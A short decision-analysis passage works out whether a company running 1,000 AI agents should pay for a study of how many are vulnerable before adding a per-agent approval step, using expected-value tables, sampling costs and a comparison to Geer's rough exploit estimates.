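A company should pay for a better figure only if some plausible result would change what it does. Suppose it runs 1,000 agents and could add an approval step to all of them for $200 per agent per year, or $200,000 a year in total. Each vulnerable agent has a 1% chance per year of causing a $100,000 loss, which is an average loss of $1,000 a year, and the step would prevent these losses. The step is worth its cost if more than 20% of the agents are vulnerable. The company thinks the vulnerable share is equally likely to be 5% or 45%.

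| Choice | Net benefit at 5% | Net benefit at 45% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Add the step to every agent | −$150,000 | $250,000 | $50,000 |
| Learn the prevalence, then decide | $0 | $250,000 | $125,000 |

Without more information, the company should add the step and expect to gain $50,000. Knowing the prevalence first raises the expected gain to $125,000, so the information is worth up to $75,000.

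A rough estimate is enough. If the company tests 30 agents at random and adds the step when more than six fail, it will choose correctly at least 99% of the time. At two days per agent and $1,000 a day, that costs $60,000. Testing 385 agents for a margin of error of 5 percentage points would cost $770,000, over ten times what the information is worth.

Now suppose the step costs only $50 per agent, and the company is confident that at least 40% of its agents are vulnerable. The step is worthwhile at any prevalence above 5%, so no plausible study result would change the decision. If 40% of agents are vulnerable, waiting six months for even a free study would add $200,000 in expected losses and save only $25,000 on the step.

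At that price, even a badly sampled figure could be enough. The earlier test of 100 systems chosen for convenience showed only that prevalence was between 6% and 96%, but that whole range is above 5%.

Geer treated the estimate of 100,000 exploits in much the same way. In the USENIX column, Geer asked whether such a rough number is good enough to inform policy, and concluded that people should depend less on products that contain more software. Geer thought this would hold even if the estimates were wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

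The company might still want better data about attacks. If the yearly chance of a successful attack were 0.01% instead of 1%, each vulnerable agent would cost it $10 a year on average, and a $50 approval step would cost more than it saved even if every agent were vulnerable. If the company can't rule out a chance that low, it should spend its research budget on logs and investigations of real attacks before it pays for another prevalence study.
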